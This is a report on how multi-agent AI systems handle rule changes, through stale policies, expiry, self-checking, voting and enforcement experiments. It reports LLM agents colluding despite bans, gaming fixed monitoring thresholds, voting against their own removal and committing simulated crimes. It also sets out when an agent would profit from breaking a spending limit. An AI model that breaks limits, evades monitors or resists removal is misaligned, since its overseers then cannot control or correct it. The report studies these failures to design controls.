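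Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Deny Without Disabling*, tested stale policies with teams of language-model agents. In each of 240 trials they reversed a permission, so that an action became forbidden in half the trials and allowed in the other half, and they counted wrong actions. Agents working from a cached policy carried out all 120 actions that were now forbidden and none of the 120 that were now allowed. When the agents reread the policy before proposing an action, they took one wrong action and completed all 120 allowed ones. The difference is this large because the policy changed in every trial. In a working system, only decisions made during the lag between a policy change and its reaching the agents are at risk.

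#### Copies in the agent's memory

Updating the policy engine does not update agents' memories. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) stored a revoked policy and its replacement in agents' memory systems, then asked an ordinary question and let the agent choose an action. Two systems returned both policies, one only after the researchers switched off its default filter. Both systems ranked the revoked policy first every time, which Shen and colleagues attribute to its more absolute wording. The agents took the unsafe action in 43.1% of 1,620 trials. Telling them to disregard superseded facts reduced this only to 37.2%, because nothing in the text showed which fact was superseded. Filtering out revoked records before the agent read them reduced it to zero.

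The rate varied widely between scenarios. In one that resembles the payment firm, a revoked policy had allowed one operator to transfer up to $1,000,000, but the prompt forbade this. The agents still made the transfer in 3.9% of trials. An external limit would stop such a payment.

Agents also hold copies of one another's permissions. *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* (2025) warns that updated descriptions of agents may not reach every agent, so an agent could keep its access to files for weeks after someone revoked it.

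#### When the old rule is the stricter one

If the treasury raises a limit, stale copies block payments that the treasury now allows. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) reports a case from a financial firm whose compliance team dropped an extra identity check for applicants above a certain credit score. The updated policy document reached the agent's system automatically, but a person had to approve it before the agent could use it. Until then, the agent kept applying the old check to these applicants. Internal audit, not the firm's monitoring, discovered this and treated it as a control failure even though the agent had been too strict.

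Faster delivery would not have helped, because the new version had already arrived. The proposed remedy is to give every policy an effective date and to treat a newer version that has not been approved as a warning that the current one may be out of date. The system would then send the affected cases to a person instead of deciding them under the old version. This remedy keeps the approval step but gives the reviewers more work whenever approval is slow.

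### Rules at least as recent as the work

Even a short lag can cause trouble when someone relies on a change having taken effect. *Zanzibar* (Pang, Cáceres and colleagues, 2019) describes how Google's permission system for services such as Drive and YouTube deals with this. In its example of the "new enemy" problem, Alice removes Bob from a document's list of readers, then asks Charlie to add new material. If a server checks Bob's access against a copy of the list from before the removal, Bob can read what Charlie added.

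Checking the very latest permissions every time would prevent it, but data centres around the world would have to synchronise for each check, which is slow and makes the service less available. Zanzibar instead attaches a time to the content:

1. When Charlie saves the new material, Zanzibar issues a token containing a timestamp later than Alice's change.
2. The application stores the token with the material.
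3. When Bob tries to read it, the application sends the token with the request, and Zanzibar must use permissions at least that recent.

A server with a recent enough copy can answer locally. Pang and colleagues report that Zanzibar answered more than 95% of checks within 10 milliseconds and was available more than 99.999% of the time over three years. AuthZed says that SpiceDB, an open-source system based on the same design, is strictly consistent by default and lets developers relax consistency for speed.

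The payment firm could use the same method for a batch of invoices that the treasury has held back until the lower limit is in place. Each invoice would carry its time of release, and a machine whose rules are older than that time would have to fetch the current ones before paying it. This protects only the new batch, because a $5,000 invoice from the morning has an earlier time and a machine with a stale copy of the rules could still pay it.

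### Limiting how long an old rule can last

#### Version numbers

The treasury can number its rule sets, with the old limit in version 41 and the new one in version 42. Each machine attaches its version number to the payments it approves, and from noon the bank gateway rejects any approval numbered below 42. Only the gateway then has to be updated immediately. It returns the 25 payments approved under the old limit, and the machines fetch version 42 and check them again, after which most will pass.

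This check blocks legitimate work unless withheld actions can be reliably retried. When Zhang and colleagues added a version check to the agents that reread the policy, wrong actions fell from one to none, but the check also withheld 37 of the 120 allowed actions. The surrounding software, not the language model, should attach the version number. In another of their tests, models wrote a complete record of an action's origin and policy version in 69% of cases, while the software always did.

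#### Permissions that expire

Permissions often outlast the consent that justified them, and nothing detects this, according to *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory. An expiry time limits how long an outdated permission can last. Suppose permission to pay up to $10,000 lasts 15 minutes and each machine renews it every five minutes. If the five agents lose contact at noon, just after renewing, they make seven or eight more payments and then stop. The expected number of breaches falls from 3 to 0.75, while 22 or 23 payments have to wait. A shorter expiry time would reduce the breaches further, but brief network faults would stop the agents more often.

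Which rules expire matters as much as when they expire. In the protocol of Chan and colleagues, a disconnected router keeps using its installed rules for a set period and then deletes them all. If the payment limit is written as a prohibition and the system allows whatever no rule forbids, deleting that rule leaves the agent with no limit. The treasury should therefore put the expiry time on the permission to pay, in a system that refuses any action that no rule permits.

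The treasury could also give disconnected machines a lower payment limit in advance. With an offline limit of $2,000, the five agents would have held back only the three large payments. The treasury would have had to choose that figure before it knew the new limit.

#### Push and acknowledgement

A server that pushes a change also needs a way to check whether it arrived. Chan and colleagues require the router to report whether each change succeeded or failed. If the router cannot install a change, it returns to its last good state and reports what went wrong.

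At the payment firm, the treasury might have 95 acknowledgements by 12:01 and a list of five machines that haven't acknowledged the change. Acknowledgements don't stop those five from using the old limit, but combined with expiry they let the treasury work out when each machine will stop. A machine stops using the old limit when it acknowledges the change or when its last permission expires, which is 12:15 at the latest if its clock is right.

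#### Staged release

A correct change can still stop legitimate work. *Agenra* (2026), which presents a policy language for agents, tested 67 systematically altered policies. Of these, 22 blocked useful work, 5 permitted too much and 2 did both. Neither checking individual requests nor seeing one task succeed reliably revealed the blocked work.

Kaptein and colleagues recommend running a new policy in a mode that only records what it would have done, then checking the results against a representative sample of tasks. This matters particularly in their framework because each policy returns a probability of violation and the engine combines them:

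v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…(1 − πₙ)

If ten policies each return 0.05 for an action, their combined score is 0.40, which may be enough to block it even though no single policy would have.

After the trial, the treasury could enforce the new rule on ten agents before extending it to the rest. During each hour of that stage, the other 90 agents would make about 54 payments above $2,000. Goujon's model avoids such delays for restrictions by letting one authorised person lower a limit at once, using controls already built into the policy. Raising a limit needs two signatures beforehand. Goujon argues that a refusal creates no new security risk. It can still harm customers, as the identity checks did, so an urgent restriction needs prompt review afterwards.

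#### Rollback

If version 42 turns out to be wrong, the treasury should follow Goujon's model and publish the content of version 41 again as version 43, then revoke the approvals issued under version 42. Reactivating version 41 itself would require lowering the gateway's minimum version, which is now 42, and that would make old approvals valid again, including any that the treasury had revoked. Rollback does not recover payments that have already gone out.

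### When an agent is halfway through a plan

Suppose an agent is working on a $5,000 invoice from a German supplier at noon. It has bought the euros and told the supplier to expect the money, and only the transfer remains. The agent could finish, stop, undo its earlier steps or make a new plan.

The safest starting point is to judge each remaining step by the rules in force when it happens, which would block this transfer. An approval from 11:55 should not override those rules. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) allows a system to reuse an earlier approval only if the policy version is exactly the same. The system therefore has to record which version the person approved, as *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) recommends.

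Finishing a plan under the old rule makes sense when stopping halfway would do more harm than breaking the new one. The treasury can allow this when it publishes the change, for example by letting agents that have already bought the currency make their transfers until 12:10. Without an end time, an agent with a long plan could rely on the old limit for days.

Stopping is simple to enforce, but it leaves the firm with euros it may not need and a supplier who expects to be paid. It works best when the task can be resumed later. In the system that Kaptein and colleagues describe, the engine can store the task's state, then either give the agent a hint about the rule or ask a person, and resume from the same point.

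The agent can only partly undo its work. *Revisable by Design* (2026), which tests agents whose instructions change during a task, distinguishes inverting an action from compensating for it. The agent might invert a transfer by cancelling it before the bank processes it. Selling the euros, probably at a small loss, and sending the supplier a correction would only compensate. The rules must also permit each of these new actions, so a ban on currency trades could prevent the agent from selling the euros.

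Replanning preserves the most useful work, but agents do it unreliably. Zhang and colleagues told agents that their proposal was out of date, explained the mismatch and gave them one chance to repair it. The agents recovered none of 120 allowed actions, whereas agents that wrote their proposal from the updated policy completed all 120. The models were from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tested six language models on long web tasks and found that even capable agents often kept relying on outdated assumptions after an update.

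Agents can also fail in ways other than continuing with the old plan. In *CALVIN-MAX* (2026), robots completed a new task 9.4 percentage points less often when they received it mid-motion than when they had it from the start, but only 4 of the 38 failed runs ended with the robot finishing the old task instead. These robot and web studies changed the agents' goals, not their rules, so they are indirect evidence about rule changes. Still, a sensible procedure is to discard the remaining steps and have the agent plan again from the current rules and a record of what it has already done.

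### Rules that depend on earlier actions

Some rules cannot be applied by checking only the proposed action. Kaptein and colleagues point out, for example, that a check limited to an outgoing email cannot detect whether the agent has just read a confidential database.

Such a rule might require an earlier step, like a check for personal data before the agent uses a record. Another might forbid a step because of an earlier one, for example by denying an agent information about one side of a deal after it has seen the other side's. At the payment firm, a rule could prevent an agent from changing a supplier's bank details and then paying that supplier in the same task. Another could limit the total paid on one invoice to $2,000, which would stop an agent from splitting a $5,000 invoice into smaller payments.

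Kaptein and colleagues keep a short summary of each task and update it after every step, so the decision point doesn't need to reread the whole history. The payment firm's summary might contain the total paid on the invoice and whether the agent has changed any bank details. After a $2,000 payment, the recorded total is $2,000, so the decision point refuses the next payment on that invoice.

A new rule may depend on facts that this summary doesn't include. If the treasury introduces the rule about bank details at noon and the summary has never recorded changes to those details, the decision point can't determine which current tasks break the rule. The firm can reconstruct the missing fact from a full log, pause those tasks, or apply the rule only to tasks that start after noon. Similarly, if the treasury introduces a daily cap, it has to specify whether the morning's payments count.

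Sending rules out to the machines also works less well when a rule depends on several agents. A machine can track a task that runs entirely on it, but tracking what other agents have done requires shared information. Kaptein and colleagues describe an implementation whose shared record can lag slightly, and they acknowledge that it may miss violations when many agents act at once. A machine with the current cap but an old total can therefore approve too much.

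Delegation creates the same difficulty within a single task. If one agent pays $2,000 of an invoice and hands the rest to a second agent, the second agent's total starts at zero unless the first agent passes on its own total. Kaptein and colleagues consider it an open question how much of the second agent's history should go back to the first.

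## How agents set and follow their own rules

So far, the treasury has set the payment limit, and software outside the agents has applied it wherever the firm needed a guarantee. Agents can take over some or all of this work. At a minimum, an agent checks its own actions against rules that people wrote. It might also decide whether to obey them, agree on rules with other agents, or vote to change the rules.

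Kampik and colleagues distinguish three kinds of agent by what each can do with a rule, or norm. A norm-unaware agent doesn't consider the rules, so something external has to make it comply. A norm-aware agent can recognise a rule and choose whether to follow it. A value-aware agent can also help to write and revise rules, because it can reason about the values they support.

The bank gateway blocks a $5,000 payment whether or not the agent knows about the limit, so it treats every payment agent as norm-unaware. But an agent built on a language model can read the limit, consider its purpose and propose a different one. The firm has to decide how much of this to allow.

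### An agent that checks its own actions

In the most limited form of self-governance, people write the rules and the agent applies them. *Think Before You Act* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that pauses before every consequential action to identify what it intends to do, review the rules that apply, and reason in writing about whether they allow the action. It then goes ahead, changes its plan and checks again, or escalates the decision to a person.

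The rules come in four layers. Bandara and colleagues tested the design on a system that orders stock for supermarkets, and the examples are from that system.

| Layer | Whom it binds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Global | Every agent | No irreversible action without a person's confirmation |
| Workflow | All agents in one process | A person must approve orders above $10,000 |
| Agent | One agent | The forecasting agent may read records but not change them |
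| Situational | The agents concerned, while some condition lasts | During a supply disruption, a person reviews every change of supplier |

An action has to satisfy every layer that applies, and higher layers prevail in a conflict. Each rule includes its reason, which Bandara and colleagues expect will help the agent handle cases the rule's author didn't foresee. At the payment firm, for example, knowing that the limit is meant to conserve cash might keep an agent from splitting a large invoice to get under it.

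To change a rule, someone edits a central store. A small program copies the current rules into an agent's prompt each time the agent calls the model, so the treasury's new limit would reach each agent at its next call without redeployment. A call already under way at noon would still use the old limit. An agent that disagrees with a rule cannot set it aside.

The agent escalates in three situations:

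- A global or workflow rule forbids the action, and no change to the plan would make it comply.
- The action is irreversible, even if it seems to comply.
- The agent is uncertain whether the rules allow the action.

Read strictly, the second trigger would overwhelm the payment firm. Money is hard to recover once sent, so a person would have to confirm all 600 payments an hour. The firm could exempt small payments, or hold each payment briefly so that it has time to cancel.

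Bandara and colleagues ran four scenarios ten times each, with varied wording, and the agents decided correctly in 38 of the 40 runs. One error involved a $45,000 order that needed approval, and the other involved a supplier missing from the approved list. Both times the agent retrieved the right rules and recognised the problem but reached the wrong conclusion. The agents escalated 19 of the 20 runs that required it, missing one, and made no unnecessary escalations.

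The check added 0.65 seconds per action on average. That delay hardly matters to an agent that makes a payment every ten minutes, but the errors would matter. If the payment agents missed one case in 20, about three of the 60 payments over $2,000 made each hour would go out without approval. With so few runs, the true miss rate could be much lower or several times higher.

Bandara and colleagues base their case for this design partly on psychological research in which people follow rules more reliably when they have internalised them than when someone else enforces them. They expect the same of agents, but acknowledge that a language model doesn't internalise a rule in this sense, because it reads the rule afresh each time. Their evaluation didn't compare self-checking with an external check, so it can't show that self-checking is more reliable. They recommend adding an external check when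 variation between runs is unacceptable.

### Choosing whether to comply

A norm-aware agent may decide to break a rule. According to Kampik and colleagues, the decision depends on how well the rule fits the agent's goals, the penalty for breaking it and the likelihood of enforcement. A purely self-interested agent would break a rule when

gain from breaking it > chance of detection × penalty

Suppose a payment agent will be charged $100 if it pays an invoice late, but paying on time would break its spending limit. The penalty for a detected breach is $1,000, and auditors detect one breach in 20. The expected penalty is $50, which is less than the late charge, so the agent breaks the limit and pays the invoice. It would keep to the limit if auditors detected more than one breach in ten, or if the firm raised the penalty above $2,000.

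Letting an agent break a rule is useful when compliance would do more harm than a breach, for example when a rule blocks payment of a $2,100 electricity bill and the power is about to be cut off. When agents belong to different owners, there may also be no one who can build compliance into all of them.

When an authority changes an explicit rule, the new version applies to every agent at once, but each agent's behaviour changes only after it has learned of the new rule and reconsidered its plans. The authority can also change behaviour without changing the rule, by auditing more often or raising the penalty. An agent that disagrees with a rule breaks it and risks the penalty. A firm can tolerate this for a rule such as "Answer suppliers within a day", but not for a payment limit, which caps the firm's losses only if agents always obey it.

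### Rules that emerge from habit

Groups of agents can also settle on a rule that nobody wrote. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) separates research on explicit norms, which authorities or institutions often enforce, from research on norms that emerge as agents interact and copy what works.

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) describes how groups of 24 agents running on the same language model settled on a shared name. At each step, two agents drawn at random each picked a name from a list of ten letters. If the names matched, both gained points, and if not, both lost points. Each agent could see only its last five exchanges and didn't know that it belonged to a group. With three of the four models, the whole group was using a single name by round 15. The oldest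 model took longer. Groups of 200 agents converged at a similar speed.

Researchers need a threshold for deciding when a norm has emerged. Kampik and colleagues report that most studies use 90% adoption. *Norm Enforcement with a Soft Touch* (2024), for example, uses it in a simulated epidemic. Some studies require 100%, which is hard to reach. Others require only a simple majority, though the group may then swing back and forth. *The Effect of Noise on the Emergence of Continuous Norms* (2023) gives 80% as an example and calls such thresholds arbitrary.

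Whether it is enough for 90% of agents to follow a rule depends on the rule. If ten of the 100 payment agents don't use the same date format as the rest, they cause some confusion, but if ten don't keep to a $2,000 limit, they still make about six payments above it every hour.

Nobody can edit an emergent rule directly, so changing it requires getting enough agents to behave differently. After a group of agents had settled on a name, Ashery and colleagues added agents that always used another one. The rest of the group switched once the added agents reached a critical share, which ranged from 2% to 67% depending on the model and the name. Below that share, the group stayed split between the two names.

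An ordinary dissenter gives in much sooner. In one test with only two names to choose from, agents switched names 97.3% of the time after their first exchange failed.

A few persistent agents can also influence which norm emerges. In *Emergence of Social Norms in Generative Agent Societies* (2024), five agents supported tipping after meals and five opposed it, but two of the supporters promoted their view. Tipping became the norm in every run. When one agent broke a norm, another reminded it.

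Emergence is a poor way to make the noon change. If the payment agents interacted once per payment, and each interaction counted as a round, 15 rounds would take two and a half hours. The treasury also couldn't be sure that the agents would settle on $2,000. Emergence suits decisions where any shared answer will do, such as the format of a payment reference.

### Justifying actions to one another

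Organisations that work together may agree on some rules without accepting a shared authority to make them. *JustAct+* (Esterhuyse, Müller and van Binsbergen, 2025) presents the JustAct framework for this situation and applies it to hospitals and research institutes that share medical data.

Each agent writes its own policies as signed statements and passes them to whichever other agents it chooses. No central component decides whether an action is allowed. An agent that wants to act instead gathers statements into a justification, which must meet four conditions:

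1. The named authors really made all the statements in it.
2. It includes the agreement, a set of ground rules that all the agents share.
3. The statements are valid together, meaning that none of the rules they contain produces an error.
4. The agreement is in force at the time of the action.

Anyone can check the first three conditions from the justification, and all agents share a record of which agreements applied when. An auditor can therefore reach the same verdict years later without seeing every policy in the system.

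In one scenario, a researcher called Amy wants to know how many patients a hospital has. The hospital has stated that it controls the patient records, so under the agreement nobody may process them, or anything derived from them, without its authorisation. Amy publishes a request for a count. The hospital runs the count itself because the records are sensitive, then authorises Amy to read the result. It could have stopped her by doing nothing, without having to reveal why.

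Another agent, Dan, states that he controls the records too. His statement is valid, but no one needs it to justify an action, so the others leave it out and it has no effect. In JustAct, agents who disagree can block actions that need their authorisation under the agreement, but they can't impose new restrictions alone.

The treasury would have the same problem as Dan if it issued its $2,000 limit as an ordinary statement, because the payment agents could leave it out of their justifications. It also could not withdraw an earlier statement that authorised payments up to $10,000, since statements remain usable once made. The new limit would therefore have to go into the agreement.

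The agents amend the agreement by negotiating outside the system and then switching to the new version together. Earlier actions remain justified under the old version. In an emergency, an administrator can pause the agents by starting a new period for which no agreement exists. No action is permitted until the agents adopt one.

Each of the five test scenarios took between about 0.8 and 2 milliseconds. The agents were scripted and shared one computer's memory, so these times don't include network delays. They also leave out the negotiations, which could take days between real organisations. The prototype gives one agent, which represents the consortium, the power to change the agreement. Esterhuyse and colleagues leave open how a distributed system would keep everyone on the same version.

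They treat enforcement as a separate choice. Their prototype lets agents do anything and records what they do for auditors. For payments, the firm would want the bank gateway to check the justification before sending the money, because an audit doesn't bring it back.

### Voting on rules

Value-aware agents can also revise the common rules. Kampik and colleagues describe two ways to start a revision. An agent can tell a regulator that it wants to take some action without a penalty and let the regulator work out the rule, or it can draft a rule itself, which is harder. *A Norm Emergence Framework for Normative MAS* (2020) assigns the drafting to specialised agents, which must agree on each change before an "Oracle" gives final approval. If the group votes on a change, each agent has to predict the effects. A selfish agent votes for changes that benefit itself, and an altruistic one votes for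 changes that benefit the group.

#### Ostrom's principles as software

Much of the thinking about how agents could govern themselves comes from Elinor Ostrom's study of communities that share limited resources, such as water. She found that they can often manage these resources without private ownership or central control, and identified eight principles behind the institutions that last. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) adopts all eight for AI governance. In *Axiomatisation of Socio-Economic Principles for Self-Organising Institutions*, Pitt, Schaumeier and Artikis had already written six of them in a formal logic of events and their effects, and built a simulation to test them.

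| Ostrom's principle | Version for software agents |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Only members may request resources, and a gatekeeper admits and expels them |
| Rules that fit local conditions | Members queue for what they want when the resource is plentiful and receive a ration when it is scarce |
| Those affected help to set the rules | Members vote on the method of allocation |
| Monitoring | A member checks a sample of the others and reports those who take too much |
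| Graduated sanctions | Offenders lose access for 5, 10 and then 15 time steps before expulsion |
| Cheap ways to resolve disputes | A member can appeal against a sanction |
| Outside authorities respect the group's right to govern itself | Assumed, because the simulation has no outside authority |
| Larger systems have several layers of governance | Left for later work |

An agent in the role of head opens a ballot to change the allocation method. Each member may vote once while the ballot is open. The head then closes the ballot and must declare the result that follows from the votes and the counting method. This declaration puts the new rule into force. Members can also vote on the counting method, under other rules that stay fixed during that vote. The result still binds outvoted members, who face sanctions if they take more than their share.

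At the payment firm, a ballot would have to stay open for about ten minutes so that every agent could vote between payments. If the old limit applied until the result came in, the agents would make about ten more payments above $2,000.

Pitt and colleagues simulated 100 members that drew on a shared pool, which refilled quickly in some periods and slowly in others. When all the members obeyed the rules but an outside party chose the allocation method, most pools ran dry after about 140 time steps. When the members voted on the method, all 100 pools lasted to the end of the simulation. However, the members voted at every step, while the outside party applied the same reasoning only once every 50 steps. The result is therefore good evidence for adjusting rules quickly, but only weak evidence that the members must do it themselves.

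With voting alone, four-fifths of the pools ran dry before step 140 when half the members were willing to take up to 20% more than their allocation and others took the wrong amount by mistake. Monitoring, with expulsion for a first reported offence, saved nearly all the pools but removed more than half of their members, many for honest mistakes. Graduated sanctions prevented every collapse and kept many more members. Appeals kept still more, although a few pools ran dry because appeals sometimes excused deliberate offenders.

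Monitoring also uses resources. In a group where everyone obeyed, checking 10% of the members at each step used so much of the resource that every pool was empty before step 150. A payment firm wouldn't exhaust its funds by auditing, but it should likewise decide how often to check based on how often its checks find problems.

#### Language models as lawmakers

The agents in that simulation voted by a simple formula. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026), language models write the laws as well as vote on them. Five agents share a fishery for up to 12 rounds, and an agent that can't cover its needs drops out for good. In each round, an agent may propose a law as a short computer program. A checker tries the program on a copy of the game and returns it for repair if it breaks fixed constraints. Valid laws go to a majority vote, together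 with a preview of their effects. The game then runs each approved law in every later round, so an agent can be fined or even removed under a law it voted against.

When fish were plentiful, the share of runs in which nobody starved rose from 52.5% without lawmaking to 75.0% with it. The increase could be due to chance, since it isn't statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. When the lake couldn't feed all five agents, lawmaking made almost no difference (0% and 2.5%).

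The vote was a large part of the problem. Across the main experiments, agents approved 531 of 2,171 proposals, including 35.4% of catch limits but only 1.6% of laws whose preview named an agent for removal. In seven of the eight models tested, agents approved their own proposals less often when the preview named them for removal than when it named another agent. For one model, the rates were 3% and 85%. But survival under scarcity rose only to 15% when one agent could enact laws without a vote, and that increase could again be due to chance.

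How a ballot describes a law can matter as much as what the law does. Rehm presented voters with a removal law from one of the games in different forms. Voters approved it 8% of the time when the preview named the agent it would remove immediately, and 55% when the removal would happen in a later crisis. Showing voters the full program didn't close the gap. So if agents vote on rules, the preview should cover foreseeable future conditions as well as today's. Otherwise the payment agents might approve a rule that suspends half of them at the end of the quarter, because it has no effect on the day of the vote.

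The models were from 2025 and 2026, and several were small versions. Letting them reason for longer raised survival under scarcity from 2.5% to 27.5%, so stronger models may govern themselves better.

### Objections and replies

An agent may misread its own rules. In the two errors that Bandara and colleagues report, the agents had been given the right rules, so better storage or faster updates wouldn't have helped. The agent's written reasoning helps a reviewer find such errors, but the model that makes the mistake also writes that reasoning, and may make a bad decision look sound. An attacker can also cause such errors by wording an invoice so that a forbidden payment seems to be an exception to the rules. Bandara and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested their design systematically against such attacks.

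They reply that an external check covers only the cases its designers described, while an agent can apply a rule's purpose to a new case. This is plausible, but their evidence is weak. They point to an agent that declined to contact a supplier missing from the approved list, which a simple lookup would also have caught. Their argument is stronger for rules that require judgement, such as an instruction to query unusual invoices, than for numerical limits.

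A group of agents may also agree on something that their owners forbid. The payment agents could vote to count each part of a split invoice as a separate payment, or get used to not reporting one another. Agreement alone doesn't show that a rule is good. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024), agents settled on shared norms without enforcement, by watching one another and trying out the norms they thought might hold. But their built-in reluctance to break a norm could keep an inefficient or harmful one in place.

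The usual remedy is to restrict what the group can decide. Rehm's checker rejects any law that creates money from nothing, however many agents want it, and the Oracle in the 2020 framework can refuse a change that all the drafting agents support. But the restrictions have to cover the harm in advance. Rehm's checker allowed laws that removed members, because the experiment was designed to permit them. Someone other than the voters also has to control the restrictions, or the group could vote to repeal them.

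Finally, copies of one model may make the same mistakes. Suppose five agents vote on whether a payment is allowed, and each is wrong 5% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong in about 0.1% of cases. If they are copies of one model and the same confusing invoices mislead them all, the majority is still wrong in 5% of cases, so the four extra votes add expense and false confidence without improving accuracy.

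Copies can even develop an error together that none of them shows alone, so testing one agent in isolation would miss it. Agents running two of the models that Ashery and colleagues tested showed no significant preference in their first choice among ten names, but groups of these agents settled on some names much more often than others. The groups' preference came from how the agents responded to their history. In one test with two names, agents with a certain history chose the first name 85% of the time. With the same history but the names swapped, they chose the second only 45% of the time.

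A firm can reduce the risk by using models from different developers, but even these can share tendencies. The agents' reluctance to approve their own removal appeared in seven of Rehm's eight models, which came from four developers. The firm should therefore test the agents together as well as individually.

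## What experiments show about central and decentralised control

In a direct comparison of central and decentralised control, the same agents would do the same work, and only who makes, applies or enforces the rules would vary. Few experiments come close to this. Two from 2026 keep the rules fixed and vary how they are applied and enforced. Several others change a rule or an order while agents are working. Many more studies compare ways of organising a team's work, which bears only indirectly on control over rules.

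### A market with a ban on collusion

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language-model agents would obey a ban on collusion. The agents competed in a Cournot market, a standard economic model in which rival firms choose how much to produce and prices fall as total output rises. Two agents each ran a firm selling the same two products and were told to maximise their firm's long-run profit. They could see past prices and quantities and keep notes, but they couldn't talk to each other.

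Firms in such a market can collude without talking, by each leaving one product to the other. The experiment set out to replicate earlier work by Lin and colleagues, in which each firm could make one product for $40 a unit and the other for $50, with the cheap product differing between firms. The price of each product was

price = 100 − total output ÷ 2

If both firms compete in both products, each makes about 47 units of the product that costs it less to make and 27 of the other. Both products sell for about $63, and each firm earns about $1,444 a round. If each firm makes only its lower-cost product, it sells 60 units at $70 and earns $1,800 a round, about $356 more. Customers then pay about 11% more.

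Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues ran the market under three regimes. The first had no rule. In the second, each agent's prompt prohibited colluding, dividing the market and restricting output, and warned that someone might be monitoring its decisions. In the third, software outside the agents monitored the market and imposed penalties.

#### How the penalties worked

A public file listed the states a firm could be in (active, warned, fined or suspended) and the permitted moves between them. Each round then went as follows:

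1. Both agents received a notice with their current status, any penalties, and advice on how to recover.
2. The agents chose their quantities.
3. A program called the Oracle checked the market's history for four signs of collusion, such as one firm dominating a product or a firm concentrating on one product. It used fixed thresholds and no language model.
4. If the Oracle opened a case, a second program, the Controller, moved the firm to a new state, provided the file allowed that move.

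A warning cost nothing. Fines were 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200, and a suspended firm could not produce anything for several rounds. A firm could regain good standing by behaving competitively for long enough. Except during a suspension, the software never blocked or altered a firm's decision.

A penalty deters a norm-aware agent only if the expected loss outweighs the gain from breaking the rule. In the example above, the lowest fine on a colluding firm would be $630 a round, while its extra profit from colluding would be $356. If each round is treated separately, collusion stops being profitable once the firm expects a fine in more than about 56% of rounds.

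#### How the experiment measured collusion

The first measure was concentration, the sum of the firms' squared market shares for a product. It is 0.5 when two firms split a product equally and 1 when one firm has all of it. The second was specialisation, which is the standard deviation of a firm's output across the two products divided by its average output. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared both with the competitive outcome:

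excess = (observed − competitive) ÷ competitive

They then sorted each run into a tier from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe). In the example, concentration is 0.54 under competition and 1 when the firms divide the market completely. The excess is 0.86, above the 0.80 threshold for tier 4.

#### Results

There were six combinations of models, with 15 runs of each under every regime, or 90 runs per regime.

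| | No rule | Ban in the prompt | External penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average total profit | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

Penalties lowered the average tier by 1.28 standard deviations compared with no rule, and by 1.21 compared with the ban in the prompt. Collusion fell in all six combinations of models. Treating each combination as one observation gives a p-value of 0.031, the lowest possible in this test with six observations.

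The ban in the prompt had little overall effect, partly because results differed between models. The average tier fell from 3.20 to 2.40 when Grok-4 Fast ran both firms, but rose from 2.93 to 3.60 when GPT-5 Mini did.

Someone other than the agents wrote the rule in both regimes that had one. The regimes differed in whether the agents applied the rule to themselves or software enforced it. The experiment is therefore good evidence that, for these models, outside enforcement restrained profit-seeking agents better than an instruction did. It doesn't test whether agents would do worse under rules they made themselves, because no group made any.

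The agents did not always obey, even with penalties. The software issued 303 warnings and 427 fines, and acted in 81 of the 90 runs. In round 25 of one run, a GPT-5 Mini firm faced a penalty rate of 100% of its profits and was still credited with no clean rounds.

The Oracle also monitored the same two quantities that the experiment used to measure collusion, and the notices advised firms to diversify. A firm that followed this advice would improve its score whether or not customers benefited. The experiment can't separate the effect of the fines from that of the advice, and the drop in profit doesn't help because it includes the fines. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents might learn to game fixed thresholds, and that a two-firm market leaves out much of what happens in real markets.

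### A town with and without a trusted host

Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) compare central and decentralised enforcement more directly in *Guardrails Between Agents*. They simulated a town where ten agents could work, talk, vote and propose laws, and could also punch, intimidate, steal and commit arson. All the agents ran on one Grok model, because a town of Grok agents had been the most violent in another company's earlier simulation. They carried out 79 main runs across four studies.

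The first three studies had a single trusted program running the town. The first tested whether recording every action in a signed log helps. The log alone made little difference. Towns with a log averaged 8.7 crimes and towns without one averaged 12.3, a small gap given that individual runs ranged from 0 to 33. When software also checked each action against a rule and refused crimes, no crimes occurred. One of the three towns with this check still collapsed, because its agents ran out of energy and died.

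Other versions of the check allowed a limited number of each crime. In one run, the agents used up their allowance for intimidation and moved on to punching. Payment agents might respond to a cap on one kind of payment by switching to another kind.

The second study compared blocking crimes with punishing them. In some towns, a victim or witness could report a crime, and the software punished the offender if it could prove the report. Proof was either uncertain, with rates taken from Australian crime statistics, or certain, because the software could look up the crime in the signed log. The table gives totals for five runs of each kind.

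| Enforcement | Crimes | Crimes by agents other than Anchor | Reports | Proven reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 191 | 39 | 3 | 0 |
| Punishment, uncertain proof | 267 | 18 | 43 | 17 |
| Punishment, certain proof | 260 | 9 | 11 | 11 |
| Blocking | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

One agent, Anchor, committed 90% of the crimes in this study. Its profile told it to "manufacture productive conflict", and in its written reasoning it treated a report against it as more conflict rather than as a drawback. The other agents committed fewer crimes where punishment was possible, but there were so few reports that it is hard to attribute the difference to the punishments themselves. In the third study, agents could report crimes from anywhere in the town, but the typical gap between a punishment and the same agent's next crime was still only one hour of simulated time.

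This helps explain why penalties worked better in the market. The firms' agents had instructions to maximise profit, and fines reduced profit. Anchor had instructions to cause conflict, and punishment didn't hinder that. A penalty can change an agent's behaviour only if it affects the agent's goals, but a block works whatever they are.

#### When the central host cheats

In the fourth study, the agents belonged to three organisations. In some runs, one organisation hosted the software that checked all the agents' actions. In others, every organisation held a copy of the signed record and checked each action itself.

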